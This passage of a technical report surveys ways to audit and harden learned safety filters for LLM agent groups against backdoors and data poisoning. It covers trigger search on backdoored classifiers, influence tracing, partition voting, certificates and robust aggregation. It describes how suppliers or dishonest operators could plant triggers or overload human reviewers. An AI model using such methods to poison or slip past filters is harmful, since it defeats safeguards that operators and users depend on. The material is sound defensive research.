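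Deleting everything on such a list would also remove good training examples. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), which proposes audits for backdoored text classifiers, recommends using the results to send items to human reviewers instead of blocking them automatically. It also recommends restricting access to the scores, because an attacker who sees them could adapt.

### From a bad decision to the examples behind it

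Influence tracing asks which training examples pushed the model towards a particular decision. Suppose the purchasing group's linear filter has let through an attack with the order reference, so the auditor has a case *x*\* = (4, 1) that the filter should have blocked. During training, each step on an example *x*<sub>i</sub> with label *y*<sub>i</sub> changes the score of this case by

−*η* · (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *y*<sub>i</sub>) · (*x*<sub>i</sub> · *x*\* + 1)

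where *η* is the step size and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the filter's current estimate that the example is harmful. Starting from the sound filter A, a typical harmless message lowers the score by 0.12*η*. A correctly labelled attack without the order reference raises it by 2.0*η*. A poisoned example lowers it by 15.9*η*, about 130 times as much as a harmless message. The auditor adds up these changes over the course of training and reads the examples that lowered the score most.

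Once the filter has learned the backdoor, as filter B has, it already classifies the poisoned examples according to their labels, so another training step on one of them would lower the score by only 0.85*η*, about seven times the effect of a harmless message. An operator that saves copies of the model during training can therefore get a clearer result than one that keeps only the finished filter.

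Influence tracing has to start from a decision already known to be wrong, so it is better suited to investigating an incident than to routine checks. It also depends on individual examples having noticeable effects. The calculation is approximate for neural networks, and if hundreds of poisoned examples each contribute a little, none may rank among the most influential.

### Rebuilding the trigger

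Trigger reconstruction tries to infer a backdoor's trigger from the wrong answers it causes. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes one such method, Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest input change that consistently forces a chosen wrong answer. For a link filter, the auditor would collect recorded attacks and look for one small change that gets them all past the filter.

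In the linear filter, the size of the smallest change that gets a typical attack past the threshold is the attack's score divided by the length of the weight vector (*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>). This is 2 / 1 = 2 for the sound filter A and 2 / √26 ≈ 0.39 for the backdoored filter B. For B, nearly all of the change is in *x*<sub>2</sub>, which represents the order reference, so the search shows both that a shortcut exists and what it is.

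A clean filter might also have a small weakness of this kind, so the auditor needs to know what size of change is normal. In a model with many classes, an unusually small change for one class stands out from the changes for the others. A filter that only allows or blocks has just two classes, so the auditor would need clean filters of the same design for comparison.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme on backdoors, says that trigger reconstruction performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds. The method worked less well when several triggers led to the same answer or when the trigger looked like normal data. An order reference used as a trigger in a purchasing message would look like normal data.

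### Eight hundred poisoned models

Text is harder to search because words are discrete, so an auditor can't adjust them by small amounts. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways around this on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some were safety classifiers trained to call harmful prompts safe when the trigger was present. Most had a poisoning rate of 10%. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples. The auditor in their scenario knows which bad behaviour to look for and has the model's parameters, but not the training data or a clean version of the model.

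The most successful method was to test a list of candidate triggers. The researchers took about 24,000 random entries from the model's vocabulary and added the true trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, in the position used during training, and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. A real auditor would do worse, because they would not know the right position or whether their list included the true trigger.

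They also tried methods that use the model's gradients to build a string step by step, but these never recovered the planted trigger and kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

The results were uneven across the safety classifiers. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each classifier labeled safe, for its strongest backdoor.

| Base model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
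|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 13% | 100% |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 1% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 14% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 1% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 8% | 96% |

In the look-up, the triggers planted in the smallest Llama, the largest Llama and Gemma worked on 83% to 100% of harmful prompts, and nothing comparable stood out in the matching clean models. However, the table gives 70% for Gemma, which is outside that range. The trigger for the OLMo classifier ranked only 23rd. The Qwen trigger ranked first, but its rank was uninformative because 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. Since the Qwen classifier rarely failed on unaltered prompts, it may have learned to react to any stray word in that position.

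A high-scoring candidate is therefore evidence of a weakness but not of a planted trigger. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measure how strongly the model's safe behaviour, such as refusing, depends on the parameters that normally produce it, and how a candidate changes that dependence:

*ρ*(*c*) = *σ*<sub>1</sub>(with candidate *c*) / *σ*<sub>1</sub>(without it)

*σ*<sub>1</sub> is the largest effect that a small change in the input can have on the gradient of the safe behaviour with respect to the parameters. They propose that a jailbreak weakens the refusal while a planted trigger bypasses it, so *ρ* drops further for a trigger. Keeping only candidates with *ρ* of at most 0.80 removed most of the false positives and almost none of the planted triggers. However, their method section sets the limit at 0.70, so the cut-off needs checking on models that weren't used to choose it.

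In an accompanying post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search based on this measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient methods. They also note that cheap fine-tuning had made many of their test models easy to jailbreak and had shifted their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by between −7.5 and +10 points, so an ordinary audit before release might have rejected such models without finding a trigger. A more capable attacker would avoid this damage and might use a trigger that depends on the situation, which no list of words would contain. The researchers expect a defence that fails on these simple backdoors to fail on better ones.

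They also argue that an auditor must know what bad behaviour to look for, because a language model contains countless harmless links between phrases and responses. For example, a request to answer in Spanish changes everything that follows. Auditing a link filter is easier in this respect, because the filter can only wrongly allow a message or wrongly block one.

### Four clean models are too few

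*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tested two detectors on a small language model fine-tuned to spot prompt injection. The trigger was a citation of an internet standard. One detector put 21 different phrases in front of malicious prompts and measured how often each phrase got them past the model. When the list included a citation of any standard in the same series, the detector separated all 30 poisoned models from the four clean ones. Without such a citation, it missed four or five of the 30, depending on the statistic used, all with weak backdoors. For a different trigger, with nothing similar on the list, one statistic failed completely and the other caught two of three poisoned models.

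The second detector works without guessing the trigger. It measures how unevenly fine-tuning changed the model's 196 adapted parts, and every poisoned model scored higher than every clean one. But on a 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.65 because the random starting point affected the measurements more than poisoning did. The threshold also stopped working when the size of the fine-tuned component changed. The detector missed every poisoned model when the component was smaller and flagged every clean model when it was larger.

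The comparison with four clean models is weak evidence. If the threshold is the highest of the four clean scores, a fifth clean model from the same process has a one-in-five chance of scoring above it. Reducing that chance to one in a hundred would take 99 clean models.

### Auditing an edge-masking model

Most operators couldn't realistically train 99 clean copies of a large language model, but a small graph network on top of a fixed text encoder is much more feasible to train that many times. An operator with recordings it trusts, perhaps staged ones, could train a hundred copies with different random starting points and learn how much their weights and decisions normally vary.

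Because retraining takes little compute, the operator could also trace influence more directly by grouping the recordings by supplier, retraining without one group at a time, and seeing which omission makes the filter block a known attack again. Several runs per group would help rule out chance. The method depends on the poisoned examples sharing a source. If an attacker spread twice as many examples as the backdoor needed across ten suppliers' accounts, leaving out any one account would still leave enough for the backdoor to work.

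In FGLGuard, each operator keeps its conversations private, so no single auditor can run most of these checks, and a dishonest operator would be auditing itself.

Researchers have built detectors for backdoors in graph models, but these look for attacks other than a supplier's trigger, which would be in the text. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) presents PRAETORIAN, which finds small groups of nodes that an attacker has attached to chosen victims. The paper reports significant improvements over existing defences in tests on four data sets and nine attacks.

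*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) relies on the observation that trigger nodes are often unusually similar. Agents that discuss the same brochure resemble each other for innocent reasons, so this method might raise many false alarms. The method also has to identify some clean nodes with high confidence before it can train its detector. According to the paper, removing triggers from the training data isn't enough, because an attacker can still fool a cleanly trained model with nodes that imitate the neighbours of the target class.

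The inputs to an edge-masking model are embeddings, which can change by any amount, so an auditor could use a gradient search to reconstruct a trigger without having to work in whole words. But the result would be a list of several hundred numbers, and perhaps no sentence has that embedding. To interpret it, the auditor could rank stored messages by how far their embeddings lie in the direction the search found, then read the top fifty for a phrase they share. This would work only if the system had stored messages containing the trigger. Otherwise the auditor would know that the filter had an unusual weakness but not which words exploit it.

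A word list avoids this problem but takes more computation. Trying 24,000 words in 150 recorded attacks means encoding 3.6 million messages. In the purchasing group, any of the four agents could write the trigger, which raises the total to 14.4 million. Two-word triggers alone would add 576 million candidates to the list.

The trigger could also be an arrangement of links instead of a phrase. With four agents, the auditor can keep the messages fixed and try all 4,096 arrangements. With five agents there are about a million, which is still feasible if the model is small. With eight there are 2<sup>56</sup>, too many to try, so the auditor would have to test a sample and the arrangements the operator uses.

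## Which training methods and system designs limit the damage?

Tests and audits can miss poisoned examples, so an operator also needs a filter that still works when some get through. Certain training methods limit how much each example can change the filter. A few provide a robustness certificate, a proof that a decision can't change unless the attacker corrupts more than a stated number of training examples. Controls on the data and fixed rules in the surrounding system can limit the damage further. Nobody appears to have tested these defences on a link filter, so the measurements below come from other models.

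### Fifty models and a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, arrange training so that each example can influence only one vote. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute a number from the content of each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all *k* models and take the most common answer.

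Suppose 50 models judge a message from the reader to the analyst, and 40 vote to block it while 10 vote to allow it. In the worst case, every example that the attacker inserts switches one vote. Fourteen insertions still leave a majority of 26 to 24 for blocking. Fifteen can at most produce a tie, 25 to 25, and then the outcome depends on the rule for ties. The general formula is

certificate = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − *t*) / 2⌋

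where *t* is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The certificate here is 14 if ties go to "allow" and 15 if they go to "block". Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part.

The proof also applies to a filter whose training data already contains the attacker's examples. If the certificate for a decision is 14 and the attacker inserted no more than 14 examples, a filter trained without them would have made the same decision. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger wouldn't fool a filter trained on clean data.

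All of this depends on a fixed assignment of examples to parts. If the operator shuffled the data and then split it into 50 parts, one extra example could move thousands of others and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. They also had to correct an earlier program that adjusted every image using averages from the whole training set, which would have let one example affect all the models. A link filter could have the same problem if one validation set determines the threshold for all 50 models, because a few bad validation examples could shift every vote.

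The operator also has to decide what counts as one example. A supplier's brochure can end up in the records of four agents. If the algorithm assigns each record separately, one brochure can switch four votes, and a certificate of 14 covers only three brochures. Assigning each episode as a whole avoids this. Assigning all of a supplier's episodes to the same part would go further, because the certificate would then be measured in malicious suppliers, however many brochures each one sent. But an attacker could register as several suppliers.

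### The cost in accuracy

More parts allow more votes but leave each model with less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the method could certify against for at least half of the test images.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
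|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

For photographs, splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 left each model only about 200 photographs to learn from, which reduced both the accuracy and the certificate. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong more than half the time, so there was no median certificate to report.

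Link filters often have less data than this. Dividing G-Safeguard's 800 staged discussions among 50 models would give each only 16. The number of poisoned examples the certificate covers can't exceed half the number of models, so protection against the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used would take about 500 models, with one or two discussions each. Protection against the 32 examples that backdoored Bowers and colleagues' classifier is more realistic. Sixty-five models would be enough if they all agreed, and a training set of 33,000 examples would give each about 500.

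A shared encoder reduces the accuracy lost to partitioning. In a version that protects only against changed labels, Levine and Feizi first learned features from all the photographs without using the labels, then divided up the labels. With 1,000 parts, the vote was 89.0% accurate and the median certificate was 392 changed labels. BlindGuard and FGLGuard already put a small model on top of a fixed encoder, so they might lose less accuracy from partitioning than a model trained from scratch. With a fixed encoder, the proof would also cover inserted examples, but not tampering with the encoder.

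Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changed labels each model can withstand. The original method pessimistically assumes that a single bad example can switch a model's vote. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 to block, and ties go to "allow". The attacker has to switch three votes, so the original method guarantees the decision against only 2 changed labels. If the three easiest models to switch need 6, 7 and 9 changed labels, the attacker has to change 22 labels, and the guarantee rises to 21.

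With this method, splitting the training data into about ten parts could work better than splitting it into many. Among correctly classified images, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 219 changed labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. A single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data had some predictions certified against up to 1,000 changed labels, 2% of the training set. These results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks and cover changed labels, not inserted examples. The advantage of fewer parts also depends on the model, since Levine and Feizi's certificate of 392 with 1,000 parts is higher than either CIFAR-10 median.

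According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, if its conjecture is true, no training method can be more robust than partition voting with the most data-efficient learner by more than a constant factor. That factor can be large in practice, so there is still room for improvement.

### Proofs for graph networks

For graph networks, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, prove whether changing a given number of training labels could alter a prediction. They use the known result that a very wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity. This turns the attacker's two-level problem into a single-level one that standard software can solve exactly. A prediction is certified if even the best attack leaves it unchanged.

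Their tests mostly used networks of citations or web pages in which only a few nodes had labels. In a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML, 20 papers had labels. When the attacker could change one of them, the most robust graph network classified 79.1% of the other papers correctly with a certificate, compared with 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. When the attacker could change four labels, no individual prediction could be certified.

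That result assumes the attacker can choose different labels to change for each target, but a real attacker can poison the training set only once. When the attacker had to make one choice for the whole test set, more than 40% of predictions survived four changed labels in each of the graph networks highlighted in the paper. An operator worried about one critical decision needs the first kind of certificate, while the second gives a better idea of the total damage.

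*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks that change nodes' features instead of their labels. The attacker can move the features of each controlled node by a limited distance, and in a backdoor attack can also alter the node being classified. For Cora-ML, the features were embeddings of paper abstracts from MiniLM, a type of encoder that G-Safeguard can also use. The researchers obtained useful guarantees even when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node. Their calculation is close to exact for small changes but underestimates robustness to larger ones.

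Agent graphs meet only some of the two certificates' assumptions. Both certificates assume the links are fixed, which is reasonable when the operator decides which agents can communicate. They were designed for one large graph, but an operator could treat a collection of episodes as one graph with many unconnected pieces.

Size is a bigger obstacle, because the exact label certificate handles only a few hundred labelled nodes, according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, while Yu and colleagues trained FGLGuard on 6,400 agent records. The limit on feature changes is also unrealistic, because a supplier can write a completely different brochure and move the embedding a long way. Neither certificate covers added episodes, which are what a supplier is most likely to contribute.

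### When one participant lies

In a jointly trained filter such as FGLGuard, a dishonest operator can send false parameters to the server. Robust aggregation replaces the server's average with a calculation that extreme values can't dominate. Suppose five operators send these values for one parameter:

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 20

The attacker sent the value 20, which raises the average to 4.84. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

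With the other four values as above, the attacker can still move the median anywhere between 1.0 and 1.1. It can do this for every parameter in every round, so many small shifts might add up. Two colluding attackers among four operators could do far more. If the values were 1.0, 1.1, 20 and 20, both the median and the trimmed mean would be 10.55.

An honest participant with unusual data can look like an attacker. Suppose the fifth operator is an honest hospital whose agents handle medical records, and it sends 3.0. The median and the trimmed mean are still 1.1, so the shared filter doesn't learn from what is unusual in the hospital's data. FGLGuard gives each domain the same total weight to prevent this. A server could instead take the median within each domain and then average those medians, but a domain's only participant could set that domain's median to any value.

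The threshold needs similar protection, since a participant could raise it by reporting harmless episodes with very high scores. If each operator chose a threshold from its own data and the server took the median, one false report would have little effect. In the experiments on Agent-SafetyBench, though, each of the four operators would have only about 22 harmless episodes for setting its threshold. A 10% false-block budget would allow only two errors among them, so the threshold would be very imprecise.

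Robust aggregation can't stop a supplier who sends the same malicious brochure to every operator. The operators would all train honestly on bad data and send similar parameters, so none would look like an outlier.

### Rewriting the training examples

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a system meant to remove attacks from the data before training. For each training example, the system finds the most similar texts in a collection of harmless ones. It then gives a language model the example and these texts, with an instruction to rewrite the example safely. Developers train on the rewritten version.

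The experiments covered five backdoor attacks on four chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the trigger produced harmful behaviour 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting with the harmless texts reduced this to 30.7%, while giving the rewriter only the instruction reduced it to 40.2%. CleanGen, an existing defence that changes how the trained model generates text, averaged 49.0%, though it did slightly better than rewriting on one of the four models.

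Rewriting increased the time for one experiment from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes, while CleanGen took 33.7 minutes. Rewriting an ordinary training set didn't lower average scores on seven language benchmarks.

Rewriting still leaves substantial risk. In a separate test without triggers, models trained on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, complied with 57–76% of harmful requests. Rewriting reduced this to 26–35%. Before the attack, the two Llama models had complied with less than 3%. Halloran and Bhatt also prove that the harmless texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any minimum probability.

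The rewriting method would need changes before use on a safety filter, which has to learn from examples of real attacks. If the rewriter made an attack harmless but left its "harmful" label in place, the filter would learn to block harmless messages, as Huang and colleagues' jailbreak detector did. An operator could ask the rewriter to preserve the meaning and change only the wording. That might remove an odd phrase used as a trigger, but it would keep a trigger such as a competitor's name and would not correct wrong labels.

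The rewriter reads the attacker's text, so it should also be a model trained to resist hidden instructions. A model of this kind protected the jailbreak detector in a single test.

### Control over data and releases

Restricting who can edit the training set blocks the simplest attack, in which an insider or intruder changes recordings and labels directly. If a second person has to approve each label change, the attacker also needs another account or a careless reviewer. But approving 500 corrected labels at one minute each takes more than eight hours, and honest mistakes stay in the data until someone approves the corrections. Neither control stops a supplier from sending malicious brochures.

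Waiting before using new reports or recordings helps against outsiders. With a 30-day delay, the operator can throw out everything from a supplier it catches within a month. But the filter can't learn from a new kind of attack for 30 days, which defeats the purpose of a system like Rapid Response. A temporary handwritten rule against the new attack could give partial protection in the meantime. The delay does little against a backdoor, because the attacker can leave the trigger unused until the filter has learned it.

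Staged release limits how many tasks a bad version can affect. The operator could first run the new filter alongside the old one without acting on its decisions, then use it for 5% of agent groups, and then for all of them. This should reveal widespread false blocks before they do much harm. Staged release also requires running two filters for a while and delays real improvements. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can wait until the full release to trigger it.

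Operators need to be able to restore a version of the filter from before it was poisoned. Suppose poisoned examples entered with version 9, and someone discovers the backdoor in version 12. The operator needs version 8, because returning to version 11 wouldn't remove the backdoor. The operator also needs the data, labels, encoder and threshold that produced version 8, and has to remove the bad examples before retraining. Until the filter is retrained, it may miss attacks that only the later versions had learned to recognise.

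### Separate filters

An operator can also train two or three filters on data from different sources, so that one corrupted source can't control the final decision. How well this works depends on the rule for combining the filters' decisions. The table assumes that each sound filter misses 5% of threats, falsely blocks 5% of harmless messages and makes its errors independently. The last two columns show the results when poisoning makes one filter always wrong about the attacker's chosen messages.

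| Rule for blocking | Missed threats, all sound | False blocks, all sound | Missed threats, one filter always allows | False blocks, one filter always blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two filters, either can block | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% | 100% |
| Two filters, both must agree | 9.75% | 0.25% | 100% | 5% |
| Three filters, majority decides | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.75% | 9.75% |

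With two filters, any rule for combining their decisions that protects against one kind of poisoning leaves the system exposed to the other. Three filters with a majority vote offer some protection against both, but need three times as much computing as one filter. The real error rates would probably be higher than if the filters made errors independently, because filters tend to fail on the same cases. Three filters that share an encoder or a judge model could also fail together if someone corrupts the shared part.

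### Rules that the mask can't override

Some links are important enough to need a rule that no training example can change. In the purchasing group, an ordinary program could reject any order above €5,000 unless a member of staff confirms it. The program checks only the amount and the confirmation, so neither the agents' arguments nor a poisoned filter can change its decision. This limits the damage however the bad data got in, but it also delays legitimate large orders and doesn't stop a fraudulent order for €4,900.

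Rules can also keep a link open, such as one that lets any agent alert a human supervisor. The final decision for each link is then

final = (learned **or** always open) **and not** always blocked

where each term is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A link that is always open is also a link that nobody filters, so an attacker who controls an agent could use it to send malicious instructions. The operator can reduce this risk by allowing only a fixed alarm code on the link, with no free text.

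Fixed rules are practical for a small number of dangerous actions. Writing one for every harmful message would replace the learned filter with the kind of handwritten list it was supposed to improve on.

### When blocking is the attack

Many security systems block by default, refusing anything they can't verify. That is sensible if the attacker wants to get a malicious message through. But a supplier who wants a competitor's offers to disappear can succeed by making the filter uncertain about them.

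A strict default can even make the attack easier. Suppose 40 of 50 models vote to allow a harmless message about the competitor. Under simple majority voting, an attacker has to switch 15 votes to reach a tie. If a cautious operator requires at least 35 votes to allow a message, the attacker has to switch only six to block it.

The right default therefore depends on what the receiving agent can do. Blocking is a reasonable default on the link from the analyst to the buyer, because a delayed order usually costs less than a fraudulent one. On the link from the reader to the analyst, a wrongly blocked offer may go unnoticed, so the operator could deliver a doubtful message but hold any order based on it until a person has checked. If the message is too dangerous to deliver, the system should at least tell the analyst and the staff which supplier's offer it withheld.

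An attacker can also overload the people who review doubtful cases. If the group exchanges 1,000 messages a day and the filter holds back 5%, staff have 50 to check, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. Poisoning that raises the share to 20% increases this to ten hours. The staff may then start approving messages without reading them, or the operator may raise the threshold. A separate alarm for a sudden rise in blocked messages, broken down by supplier and link, would give the operator reason to suspect the filter before changing its threshold.
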